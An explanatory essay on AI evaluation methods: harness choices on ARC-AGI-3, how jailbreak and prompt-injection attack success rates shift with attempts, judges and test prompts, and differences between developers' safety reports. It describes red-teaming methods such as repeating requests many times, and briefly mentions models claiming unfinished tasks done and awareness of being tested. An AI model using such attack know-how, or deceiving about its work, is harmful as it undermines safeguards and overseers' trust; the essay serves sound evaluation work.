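The foundation originally tested all models with the same minimal software. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although it had recently helped solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of this software. First, after every move, the software deleted the private reasoning the model had written before acting, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Second, although the model could still see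 its past moves and some brief notes, the software dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both. It kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, had the model summarise it instead of losing the beginning, a feature it calls compaction. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. (The 13.3% and the official 7.8% both come from the original software, but from different sets of games.)

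The ARC Prize Foundation replied that it keeps comparisons fair by using a standard approach without company-specific settings, The Decoder reported. But the foundation soon began publishing results from two setups. Its testing policy describes a "Standard harness", which is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and a "Provider Adapter harness", which uses the developer's own memory-management features.

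ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of setup affects both the score and how much extra reasoning appears to help. The standard results suggest that it helps GPT-6 Astra a great deal, at least from low effort upwards. The adapter results suggest it hardly matters, though those scores are all near 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. With the adapter, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort on the standard setup.

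The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the other runs. All the runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's testing policy. A spending limit is also part of the procedure, because a run that reaches it can't finish its games. The foundation should therefore say whether the limit still applies.

When OpenAI launched the model, it used the higher figure, writing in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted that it had made this comparison itself and gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but it is about 55 points rather than 92.

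According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave a score of 98.6%. That matches the adapter run at maximum effort, while the published figure matches the run at high effort, which scored best of the six. The difference is small, but taking the best of six runs is an aggregation rule, and it favours models with more runs.

#### A change in the ranking

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but it did so with an adapter. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a higher score on that setup, 81.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

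ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't name the setup, but its 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon agrees with the adapter score that Faisal reports for that model. If Fable's figure is also an adapter score, the two leading models swap places.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
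| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter adds 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 17 for Fable 5.2 and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, so a reader can't estimate a model's score with the adapter from its score on the standard setup, or the reverse. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead on the standard setup is more informative than GPT-6.2's 2-point lead with the adapter, where all three models are close to the maximum. But the foundation's scores, and so both leads, come from single runs.

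The list also mixes results from different setups. It shows GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard setup in the same column as newer models whose scores seem to come from the adapter. The foundation promises in its policy to label each result clearly, and it does so on its page about GPT-6 Astra. But someone who reads only the list could easily repeat the mistake journalists made in September.

### One setup for all models, or the best for each?

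A common setup seems fairer because differences in score must then come from the models, or at least from how they handle the same conditions. It is also easier for outsiders to repeat. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test.

When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, it excluded custom software because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build things around it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which someone had built special software by hand, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same approach. The high score evidently reflected the software author's work much more than the model's ability to handle something new.

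Critics of the common setup can argue that it isn't neutral, because deleting every model's reasoning after each move does more harm to a model trained to rely on that reasoning. Claude 3 had a milder version of this problem in 2024, when it wrote sentences in reply to a prompt that expected a letter. OpenAI therefore recommends testing models with the settings that customers use, which for its own models means keeping the reasoning and summarising long records. OpenAI has an interest in this advice, since it raises the company's scores. But its customers do get those features, so a test without them measures a product that nobody is likely to use.

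OpenAI's two settings also involve much less customisation than software built for a particular game. They contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and any programmer can switch them on for any task. The objection that custom software brings in human intelligence is therefore much weaker for the adapter than for the software in the Duke test. It is stronger for another setup that ARC Prize tried with GPT-6 Astra, in which the model could write and run its own programs. The model built those tools itself, but the people whose results set the human standard had no such help.

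Using each model's best setup is also a problem, because nobody knows what the best setup is. TNW reports that Nvidia built software that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level. Before that, a reader might have taken 30.2% for roughly what the model could do. A "best setup" score describes only the best setup found so far, and a company with more money and time can look harder, so the difference between two such scores partly reflects how much effort went into each.

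According to ARC Prize, one setup shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The two scores therefore measure different things, and neither 70.3% nor 100% is GPT-6.2 Astra's true score.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A company that plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's own interface should look at the adapter score, while a researcher studying what models can do with minimal help should look at the standard one. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs a score from the strongest setup available, because people who misuse a model won't limit themselves to a minimal setup. For that purpose, a low score on a standard setup is weak reassurance, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show.

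## What does an attack success rate count?

Developers often test a model's safety by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do something it shouldn't. One kind of attack, a jailbreak, gets a model to comply with a harmful request, such as one for a phishing website. Testers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate. Readers use this rate to decide which of two models is safer, whether a safeguard works, or which attack is strongest.

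Despite its name, an attack success rate is normally a share of goals rather than attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as a phishing website, and a tester may make many attempts at each one. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 50 goals and succeeds once per goal, the attack success rate can be 100% even though only 1% of the attacks worked.

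### What the rate estimates

To give the rate an exact meaning, a tester must specify four things. The goals are all the harmful requests the tester cares about, not just those on the test list. The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful. The conditions cover the attacker's resources and knowledge and the system's settings. The aggregation rule sets how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal and how many must succeed.

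The estimand, or true rate, is then the probability that an attacker achieves a randomly chosen goal under that criterion, those conditions and that rule. Nobody can observe it directly, so evaluators use a list of prompts to represent the population of goals and a judge to approximate the success criterion.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, "conceptual coherence", means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim. Rates can fail this condition even if every verdict is correct. The second, "measurement validity", means that each reported rate accurately measures its own estimand, which may not be true even if the testers agreed on every definition.

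Changing only the test conditions can change how models rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the network company Cisco, tested commercial models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A buyer would need to know which kind of attack to expect before using either ranking.

### How extra attempts raise the rate

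Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.01, this gives 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89 against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, compared with 0.31 for an older attack, GCG. For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses, eight at each of 49 settings, while GCG collected only one. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and a judge decided whether it was a success.

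Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but its success rate of 0.89 against GCG's 0.31 is poor evidence of that. GCG produces 500 versions of its attack for each goal as it runs, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of them.

They also reran Huang and colleagues' experiment to see whether the settings themselves made the model easier to attack. On the same Llama 2 model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls randomness.

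The repeated-attempt success rate can rise while the single-attempt rate stays the same if the chance of success is spread over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The success rate is then 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If at a high temperature the model complies with every request 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but almost 100% of the requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

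Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well an attacker could do by just repeating a request. They used 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 attacks and allowed about 50 attempts with each. As a baseline, Chu and colleagues sent each plain prompt once, which succeeded 31% of the time on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt 50 times at a high temperature, the rate was 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%.

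This shows that a single attempt was the wrong baseline, but the 0.83 is probably too high as an estimate of harmful answers. Many of the 160 prompts weren't clearly harmful, and the judge was a classifier released by Huang and colleagues that later did badly in a similar test.

In that later test, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each. With one attempt, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 attempts, it was 100% according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to Huang and colleagues' classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers checked informally and put it at about 42%. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

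Even 42% is far above the zero that a single attempt suggested. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. A repeated-attempt rate is therefore useful, but it isn't comparable with a single-attempt rate.

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On another model, Nguyen and colleagues first compared two attacks, DeepInception with one response per goal and rewriting with up to 25. DeepInception scored 32% and rewriting 64%. When both had up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

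#### Other aggregation rules

Testers commonly count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, but they also use other rules. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on four goals. Attack 1 achieves goals 1 and 2, attack 2 achieves goals 2 and 3, and attack 3 achieves only goal 4.

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 5 of 12, or 42% |
| Share of goals that at least one attack achieves | 4 of 4, or 100% |
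| Share of goals that the best single attack achieves | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Share of goals that every attack achieves | 0 of 4, or 0% |

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both the second and the third rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) applies a version of the last rule, counting a goal only if all k attempts at it succeed, so extra attempts lower the rate. This rule suits someone who wants to know how reliable an attack is, but a defender who can't tolerate a single failure needs the second rule.

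Readers often can't tell which rule a study used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. The testing company Promptfoo, which keeps a database of more than 400 papers on jailbreaks, reports in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that its engineers regularly have to reconstruct undisclosed details before they can reproduce a published rate.

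### The attempt curve for Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. The rates come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that tests agents with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page or an email. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the numbers from Anthropic's chart. The last two columns show what the formula predicts if p equals the single-attempt rate for every goal.

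| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Formula, 10 | Formula, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | 100% |

The ranking hardly depends on the number of attempts. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro change places, and they were almost tied to begin with. But comparing one model's rate at 100 attempts with another's at one attempt would be misleading. Opus 4.5 is the most resistant of the five models, yet its rate at 100 attempts is five times Gemini 3 Pro's rate at one attempt.

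The formula predicts too high a rate for every model because goals differ in difficulty. If goal i has its own probability pᵢ, the rate after K attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K over all goals. Unless all goals are equally difficult, this average is below what the formula gives for the average p when K > 1. Easy goals contribute most of the successes at one attempt, but an attacker can achieve each goal only once, so further attempts at them add little, and each further attempt at a hard goal is still unlikely to succeed.

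A simple mixture comes close to the Opus 4.5 curve. If 63% of goals have a success chance of 7.5% per attempt and the rest can't be achieved at all, the rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures could fit as well, so the remaining goals may still be achievable. The attempts also may not be independent, since an attack that has just failed may be more likely to fail again.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a better way to convert success rates between different numbers of attempts. The method assumes that the chance of success varies across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A tester makes a few attempts at each goal, fits the curve to the results, and calculates the success rate for a larger number of attempts.

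Even this depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A Beta distribution that matches the Opus 4.5 rates at one and 100 attempts gives about 27.5% at ten, well below the measured 33.6%. At 1,000 attempts it gives about 84%, while the simple mixture stays at 63%. Three published rates are not enough to predict how often a more persistent attacker would succeed.

#### Which attacks, and out of how many?

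The first figure means that a single prompt injection from this benchmark still works about one time in 20. Willison applies that rate to prompt injections in general. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that Gray Swan drew the benchmark's attacks from a contest among expert attackers and chose ones that had worked on several models. A typical prompt injection would probably succeed less often, and a new one designed for Opus 4.5 might succeed more often.

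VentureBeat also attributed the curve to the wrong test, presenting 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as results "in coding environments" from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The system card gives much lower rates for the coding test with Shade. With extended reasoning, they are 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. A company choosing a coding assistant could have concluded from the article that determined attackers achieve most of their goals, when they achieved a tenth in the coding test.

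Anthropic also tests its browser extension, allowing 100 attempts in each web environment but dividing the successes by the number of attacks the model encountered. It reports 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These figures aren't comparable with the 63.0%, although both tests allow 100 attempts. An attacker who succeeded exactly once in every environment would score about 1% under the browser test's rule and 100% under the attempt curve's.

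The rates for many attempts can also be based on very few goals. In a test where the model operates a computer, extra safeguards lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1% but raised its 200-attempt rate from 85.7% to 92.9%. All the 200-attempt rates in that table are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals. If so, the increase is from 12 goals to 13 and could easily be chance.

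### How judges distort the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If a is the true success rate for single attempts, harmful responses contribute TPR × a to the reported rate and harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − a). On average, then,

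reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look safer. In their example, half of each system's responses are harmful. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on system A, and 0.90 and 0.30 on system B. For 100 responses from each system, this means:

| | System A | System B |
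|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

A developer who reports only that its judge is "80% accurate" therefore hasn't given readers enough information to compare the two rates. With the TPR and FPR for each system, they can rearrange the formula:

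a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems.

Some researchers propose a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are really harmful). This removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the judge missed. In the example it gives 38% for A and 45% for B, which are both too low and still make B look worse.

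False positives matter most for safe models, because nearly all their responses are harmless. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, the reported rate will be about 6%, mostly false alarms. Repeated attempts make this worse. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would give a perfectly safe model an attack success rate of 63% over 100 independent attempts per goal.

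#### How large are these errors?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful responses, with a precision of 83.5%. Three general language models had similar or better precision but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. On these 596 responses, the classifier would count about 17% more successful attacks than the humans did, while the worst language model would count less than a tenth as many as the humans.

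*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports more pessimistic results, based on human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. An attack that makes many attempts and keeps the most harmful-looking response seemed to be the strongest against one model, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

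The near-chance accuracy applies only to difficult cases. To save effort, the researchers had humans label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. Judges would be much more accurate across all of a model's responses. But the flagged responses determine the success rate, and humans considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the same study, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that contradicted the human labels. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on individual responses.

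Judges may disagree because they apply different success criteria, not because one of them is wrong. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. Nguyen and colleagues told their language-model judge to score how specific and convincing an answer is. A vague but willing answer could count as a success under the first criterion but not the second.

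#### Do the errors change a ranking?

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models and scored the responses with their three judges. One attack, which uses languages with little training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the refusal-phrase judge and in 2.7% according to the language-model judge. Its success rate was the highest of the eight under the first judge and the lowest under the second. For one model, the researchers read the 50 responses that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

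The models' ranking was much more stable. Averaging Nguyen and colleagues' results over the eight attacks gives these success rates:

| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

Llama 2 is the safest model and Vicuna the least safe under all three judges, although the rates differ between judges by a factor of up to about 4.5. Any of the judges would therefore have worked for choosing among these models, but the choice of judge matters when choosing an attack for a safety test. The researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment, so the small gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 under the classifier could be due to chance.

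Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two Anthropic models faced the same attack. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. These differences are too large for a near-tie, and at least one of the judges must have treated the two models' answers differently.

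A model's style of refusal may be one reason. The researchers behind those figures noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, a manual review suggested that automated scoring may have penalised Claude's more nuanced refusals compared with OpenAI's blunt ones, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

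### Are the goals harmful?

An attack success rate doesn't measure harm if complying with the test prompts does no harm, even when the judge scores every response correctly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with 80% or more in some categories. Rates that high mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the prompts were not very harmful.

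Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that many did not ask for anything the policies forbid. One prompt in the "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. The researchers then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two.

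Most of the ten prompts ask whether the model can do something, without giving the details it would need. One of the two clearly allowed prompts asks whether it can write policy proposals for a candidate's campaign. A Llama 3 model asked for more information. It's hard to call that a successful attack, since the model hadn't yet written any proposals.

Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this conclusion misleading. Their audit covers only ten prompts in detail and relies on their own reading of the policy, but it is enough to undermine a claim about that category.

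Prompts like these can also make the more useful of two safe models look worse. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts are harmless, and neither model complies with the other 60. A model that answers the 40 harmless prompts has an attack success rate of 40%, while one that refuses everything has a rate of 0%.

Categories are hard to compare even when every prompt is harmful, because nobody has matched the difficulty of their prompts. A model may do worse on hate speech than on crime only because the hate-speech prompts were more cleverly written. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its system card for not comparing risk areas in its tests of longer conversations. Comparing categories would make more sense if the prompts were sampled from real user requests, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in practice.

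### When a success rate is the wrong thing to ask for

The two conditions apply only when somebody compares one attack success rate with another. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming in general, which testers often use to find out whether a failure is possible at all or to discover kinds of failure nobody had thought of. One working attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, and a developer can fix it without knowing how common it is.

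A 2024 workshop version of the paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper softens this position by setting out when they can be compared. This is more useful because a developer that runs the same attacks on an old and a new model, with the same number of attempts and a judge it has checked on both, has a reasonable basis for saying which model resists them better.

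Their argument has had some influence. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Application*, teaches the two conditions, and Nguyen and colleagues designed their study around similar distinctions. The experiments behind the argument mostly use Llama 2 models from 2023, so numbers such as 0.83 are of little use for judging today's systems. But the formulas for repeated attempts and judge error don't depend on the model, and the number of attempts still makes a large difference in the Opus 4.5 results.

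The right number of attempts to measure depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each with a government that tries thousands of variations on one target. A single-attempt rate is more relevant to the phishing campaign, and a repeated-attempt rate to the government's attack.

A tester who has saved every response and verdict can calculate both rates, and someone else can later apply a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that if only the final percentage is saved, it is often impossible to correct the comparison. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the data saved from earlier experiments were not detailed enough.

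## Do AI developers' safety reports measure the same things?

In April 2025, OpenAI published a safety report on its new model o3. It included results from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Developers use the test as one sign of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. o3 scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1, so it looked no more capable in this area.

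OpenAI used a version of the test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the non-profit that makes the test, recommends a version in which the model must find every correct choice. When SecureBio ran both models on that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use this case to show why developers should explain such choices. OpenAI did state which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

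The easier, single-choice version of a question can hide progress. Suppose a question asks why a loaf didn't rise, and the single-choice version offers dead yeast and four wrong answers. An older and a newer model both pick dead yeast and get full marks. The recommended version lists three correct reasons. The newer model finds all three and the older one finds only the yeast, so only the newer model gets the question right.

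The stricter version also magnifies small gains. If a question has five choices and a model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability q⁵. Raising q from 0.81 to 0.85 then lifts the score from 35% to 44%, and these two scores match SecureBio's results for o1 and o3.

This simple model doesn't fully explain the tie at 59%. If an AI model that accepts several choices picks one of them at random, and guesses when it accepts none, the same gain in q should raise its single-choice score from about 57% to 65%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated. That could happen well below 100% if both AI models already solve every question they can solve by elimination. Chance may also have contributed, because the test has only about 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly 3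 percentage points.

The two pairs of scores differ in more than answer format. OpenAI used an early variant with slightly different questions, and a different organisation ran each comparison. The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of answer format, but it is enough to undermine the conclusion that o3 had made no progress.

Human scores can't be compared across the two versions either. SecureBio's paper on the test reports that expert virologists averaged about 22% on the recommended version, answering questions that suited their specialities. That is half of o3's 44% on the same version. Using the 59% from the easier version instead would make the model look 2.7 times as good as the experts. But the experts would presumably have scored higher on the easier version too, because random guessing among five choices gets 20% on that single-choice version and only about 3% on the recommended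 one.

Reed and colleagues' own paper contains such a mismatch. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores, so Reed and colleagues added some and concluded that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. They acknowledge in a caption that, on one of the tests, the virologists took a harder version than Gemini did. The other five comparisons don't have this problem.

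### An audit of three reports

The virology case comes from a wider audit of the safety reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues checked what each report disclosed about its chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a reporting standard. They picked companies that had promised to test for these risks and that published more detail than most.

For most tests, two analysts independently rated the report on each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst did the initial ratings for Gemini. All three researchers then discussed the ratings and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

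Of 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. These totals use the best rating that any test in any report received on each criterion, so they make the reports look better than they were individually. OpenAI's account of one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and its account of another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

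Even the number of criteria in the standard depends on how they are counted. The paper also gives the total as 28, which counts every question in its checklist. But the checklist has alternative questions for human and automated grading, and for tests with and without a human baseline. Counting one set of grading questions and only the questions for tests with a human baseline gives 23.

All three reports used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind's report included labelled confidence intervals but no expert scores, while the other two included expert scores but no labelled intervals. Readers could therefore judge how precise Gemini's score was, or how Claude and o3 compared with experts, but couldn't do both for any of the three models.

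The seven criteria that nobody met include reporting full details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of tries and computing time that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers didn't bring it out.

None of the reports included an example question from a test either. This matters most for private tests, such as the 33 questions on bioweapons that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Readers can't tell whether those questions test knowledge of simple facts or the ability to plan. Scores based on so few questions are also imprecise. If a model got half of them right, the 95% interval would extend about 17 percentage points either way.

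The audit covers only three reports and one kind of risk, and the auditors had helped write the standard they applied. It also measures disclosure, so two companies could satisfy every criterion and still use different versions of a test. Reed and colleagues thought reports had become more detailed over time and recommended repeating the audit on newer ones.

### The same names in newer system cards

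Newer system cards cover many more topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Both it and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same week, have sections on harmful requests, prompt injection and deception. The companies define their measures differently, even though the matching headings may lead readers to compare the scores.

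| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Share of attacks that succeed, split by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards (February 2026) | Robustness score, where 1 is perfect, with separate scores for two ways in (GPT-5.6) | No |
| Harmful requests | How often the model gives an undesirable response, with and without extra instructions (Mythos 5.1) | Whether answers to disguised requests are "not unsafe", after removing prompts that all OpenAI's models passed (GPT-5.2) | No |
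| Deception | Stating a known falsehood on instruction; claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't (Mythos 5.1) | Leaving out known obstacles when reporting on work (GPT-6.2) | Only the reports on unfinished work are close |
| Evaluation awareness | Share of transcripts in which signs inside the model link awareness of a test to a choice (Mythos 5.2) | Includes remarks the model writes about being tested (GPT-6.2) | No |

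Google DeepMind says that its model cards only summarise the results of its safety tests and that the full results are in separate safety reports. Comparing its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) with one of Anthropic's cards therefore means comparing a summary with a full account.

#### Prompt injection

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The security company NeuralTrust quotes a robustness score of 0.910 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks through function calls, which are the model's requests to run other software. It quotes a score of 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services.

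OpenAI and Anthropic used attacks from different collections and delivered them to the models in different ways, so converting 0.910 into a failure rate of 9% would not show that OpenAI's model is twice as safe as Anthropic's. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI described its test as measuring robustness to "known prompt injection attacks". If it tested GPT-5.6 in the same way, a high score is little evidence of robustness to attacks designed specifically for that model.

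Six weeks after OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the company had added prompt-injection results to it. The model rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. Calling both "prompt injection" is a broad use of the term, because many people use it only for instructions hidden in outside material. An outside benchmark that Anthropic uses is called "Indirect Prompt Injection", which makes the narrower meaning clear. An average over both kinds of attack would look better as the share of direct attacks rose.

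Anthropic's two rates for 200 attempts should be comparable because they come from the same model and test, but they may be based on only 14 goals. Both are multiples of one-fourteenth (11/14 and 8/14), like the rates in the company's earlier computer-use test. If this test also had 14 goals, the safeguards blocked the attacker on three more of them, which may be a real improvement but is weak evidence for a drop of 21 percentage points.

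#### Harmful requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether a model helps with harmful requests, but each defines harm by its own policies. For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI added jailbreak techniques to its harmful prompts and checked whether the answers were "not_unsafe" under the relevant policy. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure. Anthropic separately tests harmless requests to see whether a model refuses too much.

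OpenAI also removed prompts from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests, if all of OpenAI's own models had consistently handled them safely. It did this because nearly every model was handling nearly every prompt safely, which made improvement hard to see. The filtered test works well for tracking OpenAI's own models, but it can mislead anyone who runs it on a competitor's. The invented figures below show how this could happen if OpenAI removed 900 prompts from a collection of 1,000.

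| | Unsafe answers to the 900 removed prompts | Unsafe answers to the 100 remaining | Score on the 100 | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 0 | 10 | 90% | 99.0% |
| Competitor's model | 20 | 5 | 95% | 97.5% |

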